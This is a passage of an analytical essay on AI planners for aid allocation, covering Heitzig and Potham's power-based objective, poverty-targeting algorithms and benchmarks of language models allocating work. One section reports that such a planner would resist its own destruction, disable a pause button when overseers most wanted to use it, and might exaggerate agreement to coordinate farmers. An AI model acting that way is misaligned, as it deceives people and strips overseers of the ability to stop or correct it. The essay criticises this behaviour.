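Heitzig and Potham prove that reducing one person's power from one bit to zero can't be offset by any gains to k other people who start with one bit each, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Before the loss, all k + 1 people have one bit, so the sum inside the logarithm is (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ), which is at most 1. Afterwards, the person with no power contributes 1 and the others always add something, so the sum is higher and P is lower.

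With ξ at 1, this protects a person only against being outweighed by one other person's gains. Suppose everyone in the district has two certain options. Leaving one person with a single option raises the sum by 0.5, while giving someone else a third option lowers it by 1/6. Giving four people a third option would therefore outweigh leaving one person with no choice.

The ministry could raise ξ to 20, which protects each person from being outweighed by gains to about a million others. But the measure would then behave almost like leximin. Giving one person four options instead of two would outweigh any gains to a million people who already had four.

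The trade-offs are milder away from these extremes. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) calculate examples for ξ = 1. If someone with 20 options loses one, the planner can compensate by giving two more options to another person with 20, or five more to a person with 40.

Like M0, the formula has the problem that its result depends on who is on the list of people. Every new person lowers P unless they are all-powerful. If a third person with one bit joins two people who have one bit each, P falls from 0 to −0.58, so a planner would have a reason to discourage births and arrivals. If the list includes only the living, P rises when someone dies. If the dead stay on the list with zero bits, the planner has a reason to keep people alive, but a weaker one for those who had little power. Heitzig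 and Potham expect questions of population ethics to arise, but don't try to settle them.

### How such a system would probably behave

In toy models, the formulas produce several welcome kinds of behaviour, such as sometimes asking for confirmation before obeying. In one example, a person gives or confirms the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces C by 1%. Her capability for getting what she wants is 0.891 if the system obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once.

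The system would also avoid giving people too many options. Suppose someone picks the right option from a menu of two 88% of the time and makes more mistakes as the menu grows. With ζ at 2, the best menu for her has about six options, and a menu of 20 gives her hardly more power than a menu of two. The system would also make binding commitments when it could, because people can plan better if they know how it will respond.

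Heitzig and Potham also expect some behaviour that they haven't analysed formally. The system would usually follow social norms and divide resources equally. It would give someone the means to harm themselves only if it estimated that they were very unlikely to do so. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. For example, if each farmer would maintain a shared canal only if she expected the others to, the system might exaggerate how many had agreed.

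The system would usually prevent its own destruction too, since people who rely on its help would lose power permanently. It would let them pause it unless they were likely to do so often or depended on it too much. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it, and the system leaves the pause button enabled if the chance of a pause at each step is less than about 1 in 11.

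That calculation seems too generous. It raises the number of bits to a power, whereas the main formula raises 2 to a power that depends on the number of bits. Under the main formula with ξ and η at 1, the system would disable the button if the chance of a pause were more than about 1 in 1,000. Under either calculation, the system would disable the pause button when a ministry was most likely to use it.

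Heitzig and Potham point out that such behaviour occurs only when it increases human power as L measures it, and say it is unclear whether the behaviour is undesirable. It is clearly undesirable for a ministry, because officials would most want to stop the planner when its model was wrong, and the planner would use that same model to decide whether to let them. The proposed remedies include penalising any gap between what people believe and what the system predicts about others, and making the system assume that it may break down or become corrupted, which should discourage it from making people dependent on it.

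Experiments have barely begun to test any of this. Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from part of the space. Although the robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but the experiment didn't test how the robot would divide power between people, because there was only one person, and that person had no reason to pause the robot. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper leaves larger tests to a companion paper.

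### Whether the planner can do without a list

Heitzig and Potham think it is difficult to decide which capabilities matter, and they hope to avoid doing so. Their best argument is that important things don't need special weights if they help people reach almost any goal. Someone who is ill, illiterate or afraid to leave the house can do less of nearly everything, so the planner has a reason to help even if its objective doesn't mention health, schooling or safety.

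The strength of that reason depends on how finely someone has divided the goals. Suppose a man has an illness that he has a 0.8 probability of surviving without treatment. The planner can give him either the treatment, which makes survival certain, or a radio with eight stations, and the world model treats listening to each station as a separate goal. The table shows his power with ζ at 2, ignoring delays and assuming that he can reach all his goals if he survives.

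| Other goals on the list | Power with treatment | Power with the radio | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 bits | 3.53 bits | Radio |
| 20 | 4.32 bits | 4.16 bits | Treatment |

The planner's decision depends on the number of other goals, even though the man's illness is the same in both rows. If the rows describe two men instead, the planner treats the one who could already do more and gives the other a radio. Neutrality causes this, just as Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom caused the problem with hopping home. If someone can reach each of k goals for certain, their power is log₂ k, so ranking people by power is the same as ranking them by how many options they have. Relieving pain in the last week of a person's life would count for very little, because it opens up few other goals.

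Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure, whether by mistake or through manipulation, if some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest instead treating every state in the world model as a goal. But someone still has to decide how detailed the model should be, and a model with eight radio stations and only two states of health would produce the same bias.

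They also suggest that the system could learn which goals people probably have and count those for more. This would help with the radio, but the probabilities would act as weights, and a woman who had given up hope of an education might get less help getting one. So even if the ministry measures power, it still has to choose dimensions and weights. It would just make those choices when designing the world model, where residents are much less likely to notice them.

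### Giving credit for offers

Heitzig and Potham mention that designers could use power as a constraint on a system with some other goal. The ministry could keep its deprivation index and rule out plans that reduce long-term power. But a constraint on total power wouldn't protect the 20 households that want to stay in the old village. If every household started with two certain options and ξ were 1, leaving those 20 with only one option each would raise the sum inside P by 10. Giving each of the other 80 a third certain option would lower it by about 13, so the constraint would allow the forced move.

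A more direct protection is to stop counting a deprivation once an adult has turned down a real offer to end it. The planner would then bring M0 to zero with 80 moves and 20 refusals, and would gain nothing by demolishing the old houses. But it would have a new reason to make bad offers, because a refusal costs less than a house. Officials should require it to keep every offer open and check how many people accept. If most households refuse to move, the new settlement is probably too far from work, and the ministry should go on counting them as deprived.

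## What existing aid-allocation algorithms show

Before the ministry can offer anyone a house, it has to find out who needs one. Governments have used formulas for this for decades, and these formulas are the existing systems most like the planner. They can go wrong in three ways. The target may be wrong, as when officials want to help people who are ill but select them by income. The prediction may be poor, because nobody has measured the target for most households and officials have to estimate it with a model. Better satellite images may improve that estimate, but they can't correct a wrong target. Finally, officials may divide the budget badly even when the predictions are good.

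### Proxy means tests

A proxy means test predicts a household's consumption from characteristics that officials can check, such as housing materials, education and assets. Officials survey a few thousand households in detail and fit a formula that links consumption to these characteristics. They then record the characteristics of every household and pay a fixed amount to each one whose predicted consumption is below a threshold.

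Suppose the formula starts at $1.40 per person a day, adds $0.70 for a cement floor and subtracts $0.10 for each child. It predicts $1.10 for a family with three children and a dirt floor, and $1.80 for the same family with a cement floor. If the threshold is $1.50, only the family with the dirt floor gets paid. If the other family's only earner then loses his job, the prediction stays at $1.80 because neither the floor nor the number of children has changed.

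Researchers usually judge these tests by two error rates. The exclusion error is the share of poor households that the test misses, and the inclusion error is the share of selected households that aren't poor. For a basic test in nine African countries, Yamin cites an average exclusion error of about 72% and an average inclusion error of about 37%. At those rates, for every 100 poor households in the population, the test selects roughly 44 households, of which 28 are poor. The test misses many poor households partly because its predictions cluster around the average, so few of them fall below the poverty line. Raising the threshold would select more poor households, but also more that aren't poor.

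Better models help somewhat. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (Gonzales Martinez and Cooray, 2025) reduced the exclusion error in Indonesia from 28% to 20% by accounting for similarities between neighbouring regions. The African error rates are much higher, but the Indonesian study defined "poor" as the poorest 40% of households, who are much easier to identify than a small minority.

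### Phone records in Togo

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo used machine learning to choose recipients for an emergency cash programme called Novissi. Satellite-based maps identified the poorest regions, and a model then estimated each phone subscriber's poverty from patterns in calls, top-ups and movement (reviewed in Tan, Wang and colleagues, *Poverty Mapping*, 2026).

If we picked one poor and one non-poor person at random, the phone model would rank the poor one as poorer about 70% of the time. Ranking them by prefecture would be right 64% of the time, and by canton 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The phone data therefore improved on geography in an emergency when other data were out of date or missing, but the model still made many mistakes about individuals.

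In Afghanistan, phone records identified extremely poor households almost as well as survey data on assets or consumption did. Phone records scored 68%, compared with 73% for assets and 71% for consumption, and combining phone and survey data raised the score to 78%. But phone records can't identify people without phones, who may be the poorest. In Rwanda, phone users were considerably richer and better educated than the general population.

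These models also predict wealth poorly outside the country they were trained in. Models trained and tested within Rwanda or within Afghanistan explained about 33% of the variation in wealth, but a model from one country explained only 5% to 7% when applied to the other. A ministry therefore couldn't safely use a planner's model of poverty from a neighbouring country, even if the model had worked well there.

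### Predicting several deprivations at once

Most of this research predicts consumption or wealth, but some of it predicts multidimensional poverty. The table gives four results from Tan and colleagues' review. A correlation, r, of 1 means predicted and measured poverty lie exactly on a rising straight line. R² is the share of the variation that a model explains. For a simple linear fit, it equals r squared, so Senegal's correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83.

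| Place | What the model predicted | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal | Multidimensional poverty by area | r = 0.91 |
| Rwanda | Multidimensional poverty by sector, a local administrative unit | r = 0.88 |
| Fujian, China | Multidimensional poverty by county | R² = 0.93 |
| Brazzaville, Congo | Multidimensional poverty by household | R² = 0.71 |

Three of these four results are for areas, and a good prediction for an area can be of little use for finding poor households. Suppose six of the ten households in one village are poor, and two of the ten in another. A planner who chooses ten households using a map that gets both shares exactly right will pick everyone in the poorer village, which helps four households that aren't poor and misses two that are.

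Some dimensions are also easier to predict than others. In the Philippines, a model using satellite and map data explained 63% of the variation in wealth, 49% in education and 36% in access to electricity. A planner that relied on such a model would have much less accurate estimates of some dimensions than of others, even if the ministry had weighted them equally.

A model with a high R² can still make large errors, even about whole neighbourhoods. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, trained a model on satellite images to predict the average wealth of about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its R² was 0.75, near the top of published results. But the ranges they calculated to contain the true value 90% of the time had a median width of 28.7 points. Centred on the average neighbourhood, a range that wide runs from about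 18 to 47, or from homes with basic floors and few durable goods to homes with televisions and refrigerators.

The two findings are compatible because R² measures how much better a model predicts than guessing the average for every place. Wealth varies widely across Africa, so a model can explain most of the variation by distinguishing prosperous cities from remote villages, yet still be unable to tell two villages apart. When Pettersson and colleagues used the predictions to classify neighbourhoods as above or below a poverty line of 20, the model misclassified 20% of those below the line and 13% of those above it.

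Multidimensional poverty is also difficult to measure because area data rarely record which deprivations fall on the same household. Gerovska Mitev and Stojkoski (2026), in *Estimating multidimensional poverty under incomplete data in North Macedonia*, combined seven census indicators with distances to six kinds of service. They estimated that 5.01% of households were poor, assuming that deprivations were independent where they couldn't observe the overlap. Without that assumption, the data were consistent with any figure from 2.01% to 17.44%.

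The data could show that small rural municipalities were poorer than nearly all the municipalities of the capital, however the deprivations overlapped, but not how the eight larger regions ranked. A planner using these data would have good grounds for sending help to some rural municipalities, but not for dividing a budget between regions.

### Judging predictions by the decisions they produce

Since the planner's job is to spend money, a better test of its model is whether the money goes to the right places. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana et al., 2026) applied this test to Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative divisions, using phone and satellite data from 2013. A programme that used the paper's map to pick a quarter of all divisions would reach 83% of the poorest quarter, compared with 45% if it picked the divisions that are darkest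 at night.

The map worked less well for smaller programmes. A programme that could cover only 100 divisions would reach 55 of the 100 poorest. The results also varied widely by region. When Algama and colleagues trained the model without data from one province and tested it there, it found 94% of the poorest quarter in the Western Province but only 46% in the Northern Province, which had been through a civil war.

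But "poorest" in all these figures refers to an index of assets from the 2012 census. When Algama and colleagues compared the index with official estimates of consumption poverty for 331 larger divisions, it identified only 17 of the 25 poorest. A model that predicted the asset index perfectly would still miss the other eight. Every division below the asset cutoff they used for training was rural, so the model had no training examples of urban poverty.

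In Brazzaville, the model with the best fit would have led to worse decisions than one with a slightly poorer fit. *Contextualized Poverty Targeting through Multimodal Spatial Data and Machine Learning in Congo* (Jung, Kim and Steiner, 2025) predicted a multidimensional poverty index for each household and simulated transfers to the households each method selected. The table shows each method's poverty reduction as a share of what perfect targeting would have achieved.

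| Method | R² | Reduction in poverty rate | Reduction in poverty gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.709 | 76% | 90% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.703 | 94% | 98% |
| Proxy means test with family size | not reported | 73% | 92% |

The neural network was poor at identifying deep poverty, so it closed slightly less of the poverty gap than the older proxy means test. A ministry that chose its model by R² would still have picked the neural network, because its R² was higher.

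The rule that turns predictions into payments can matter more than the predictions. In Yamin's simulations, a rule that treated a simple model's predictions as exact achieved 14.6% of the improvement possible with perfect information. Switching to a more flexible machine-learning model raised this to 20.7%. Keeping the simple model but using Yamin's rule, which allows for uncertainty, achieved 24.5%.

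A planner can also spend part of the budget on surveys. Pettersson and colleagues' procedure excludes neighbourhoods that are almost certainly above the eligibility line, gives aid to those almost certainly below it, and surveys the rest. The planner sets the largest share of eligible neighbourhoods it is willing to miss, and the procedure then determines how many neighbourhoods to survey. In simulations, this procedure delivered considerably more aid to each eligible recipient than the alternatives tested.

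Sending money where a map shows the deepest poverty can also concentrate aid too heavily. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal poverty mapping and geographic transfer allocation*, found that moving aid to Zambia's most deprived areas would reduce the severity of poverty by 30% more than current practice. Without full household data, however, this made the distribution of aid very uneven, so they suggest methods that spread it more widely while still prioritizing severe poverty.

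### The price of not knowing who is poor

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates the cost of these errors. For each of 34 countries, the researchers used 60% of the households in a national survey to train a model that sets a household's payment based on its characteristics. The models used between 40 and 420 characteristics, depending on the country. The researchers then calculated payments for the other 40% of households and used their recorded consumption to see who would still be poor. The poverty line was $2.15 per person a day in 2017 prices, adjusted for differences in the cost of living.

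Reducing extreme poverty to 1% in each country would cost $211 billion a year, but only $52 billion if officials could see exactly what each household consumed. Without that information, about three quarters of the money would go to people who aren't poor or would give poor people more than they need to reach the poverty line. Extending the $211 billion estimate to the rest of the world, for a global poverty rate of 1%, gives $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of the world's GDP.

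Simpler programmes cost more. The cost rises by 39% if everyone who qualifies in a country has to get the same amount, and by 45% if officials know only which region people live in and whether it is urban. In Togo, using satellite images instead of household characteristics would raise the cost of the transfers by 18%. A questionnaire for every household there would cost an extra $16 million but save $272 million in transfers. A proxy means test with payments of the size common today couldn't reduce poverty very far at any budget, because the payments are too small to lift many people over the poverty line.

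All these figures depend on a single monetary target. With the World Bank's newer line of $3.00 a day in 2021 prices, the cost rises by 64%, to $347 billion. The monetary target also makes the problem much easier than the ministry's. The calculation assumes that a dollar given to a household raises what it can consume by exactly a dollar, so nobody has to estimate how well the transfer works. Health and schooling allow no such assumption, because the effect of a dollar depends on whether there is a clinic or a teacher nearby.

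Someone who consumes $2.20 a day and needs half of it for medicine isn't poor by this standard. The estimates are good evidence that governments could nearly end one kind of deprivation at a cost the world could afford, but they don't measure the cost of ending the others.

### The most deprived and those who gain most

Some people gain more than others from the same payment, and they may not be the poorest. If a dollar did the same for everyone, the planner would only have to find the people with the least. Sahoo and colleagues cite a study of cash transfers in rural Kenya by Johannes Haushofer and others, which found somewhat larger effects on income and consumption among households that would have been somewhat less poor without the transfer.

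Suppose household A lives on $1 per person a day, and a transfer would raise this to $1.50. The same transfer would raise household B from $2 to $3.20, because B has a shop to invest in. If the poverty line is $2.15, the transfer would close $0.50 of A's poverty gap or all $0.15 of B's, so a planner that minimises the poverty gap chooses A. A planner that maximises total consumption chooses B. A planner that maximises the sum of the logarithms of consumption values equal percentage gains equally, so it also chooses B, which gains 60% while A gains 50%. If B reached only $2.90, a gain of 45%, this planner would choose A.

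Haushofer and colleagues concluded that selecting people by deprivation alone was unattractive in their setting unless the planner cared a great deal about redistribution. But a ministry that acted on this conclusion would repeat the problem Sen found in utilitarianism, because illness or disability may itself reduce the income a person gains from a transfer.

The answer also depends on which gain the planner counts. A PROGRESA ranking designed only to raise school attendance would have put richer households first. The people who would gain most in health, schooling and income could be three different groups. To find them, the planner needs experiments or other good evidence of each programme's effects, whereas a survey is enough to find out who is deprived.

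### When people respond to the score

People may also change their behaviour, or their answers, once money depends on a score. Colombia has used a poverty score called SISBEN to decide who can join its social programmes. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that, around the time local officials received the formula, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores at the eligibility threshold, with far more households than before just on the eligible side. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were arranging scores to win votes.

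This is a case of Goodhart's law in which some of the people gaming the measure were responsible for collecting it. A planner that learned from such records would treat a politician's favours as evidence of need.

One defence against manipulation is to use only characteristics that are hard to fake, so Sahoo and colleagues left out total income, food insecurity and fertiliser use. A programme that used only geography would be even harder to manipulate, but the 45% increase in cost is a lot to pay for that protection. The protection may not always be necessary, since Sahoo and colleagues also cite a study in Indonesia that found little evidence that eligibility rules distorted what people bought.

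Another defence is to predict the manipulation. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, who also studied PROGRESA, developed a method that estimates how hard it is for people to change each behaviour and gives less weight to those that are easy to change. They tested it in Kenya with an app that paid people according to how they used their phones. When people knew the rules, this method produced better decisions than a standard one. Residents need to see a ministry's formula to challenge it, and this method lets the ministry publish the formula without making it useless.

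### Language models in charge

The systems described so far follow a rule that people chose. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead let 20 language models decide how to allocate work. In each of 63 cases, a model assigned 50 questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. The questions came from standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. If a recipient answered a question incorrectly, the allocator could pass it to another recipient.

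Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them, which depended on the length of the answers. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of questions each recipient got, so it was 1 when everyone got the same number. The score was efficiency times fairness, so an allocator could halve fairness without losing points if it doubled efficiency. The table gives average results for three of the models and three simple rules.

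| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the highest-scoring model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Grok-4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| One of the most efficient recipients so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

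Random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models, and two of the simple rules outscored all 20. Models that people rated highly in conversation often did badly here.

Shi and colleagues' conclusion that most models have a strong utilitarian preference seems doubtful. They base it on how much inequality the models accepted, but an allocator aiming only for efficiency should have come close to 122, and no model got above 70. Grok-4's allocations were barely more efficient than random ones and much less equal. A simpler explanation is that the models were bad at the task. The lower-scoring ones tended to rely on recipients' initial ratings rather than their later performance. Each model also had only the last three rounds of history available, while the simple rules used running totals.

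The results changed with the wording of the instructions. Threatening penalties for high inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average and reduced efficiency by about 6 points. That change may be reasonable, since the model can infer from the threat what its principal wants. But restricting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning reduced its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45, even though a length limit contains no information about the principal's goals. A ministry wouldn't want the way its budget is divided to depend on how much text the planner was allowed to write.

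In this benchmark, "welfare" is the number of test questions a piece of software receives. No recipient needs a question more than another does, or benefits from answering it. The benchmark is therefore evidence of how well these models balanced two numbers over a long series of choices, but not of how they would treat people.

The models also date from 2025. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) included a newer one, GPT-5.6-Terra, in a study of how models judge the fairness of their own share. Each model played one of four pirates dividing treasure and answered the same questions as 150 people. GPT-5.6-Terra agreed with the people's answers 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller model. The models were much more likely than people to approve of divisions in which nobody would prefer someone else's share. They tended to consider their own payoff when asked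 whether to swap shares, but more often applied a standard of fairness when asked whether their share was acceptable. The study didn't ask the models to divide anything between other people, so their answers may not match how they would allocate.

None of these systems had an open-ended objective covering several parts of people's lives. The Brazzaville system came closest, but it predicted a fixed index and only chose who would receive simulated transfers. A system that can only choose recipients can't close a market or put a well beside a dangerous road, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence about a planner with those powers. Researchers could test such a planner more directly by giving a model control of the clinics, roads and markets in a simulated district, scoring it on health and schooling, and recording what happens to safety and friendship.
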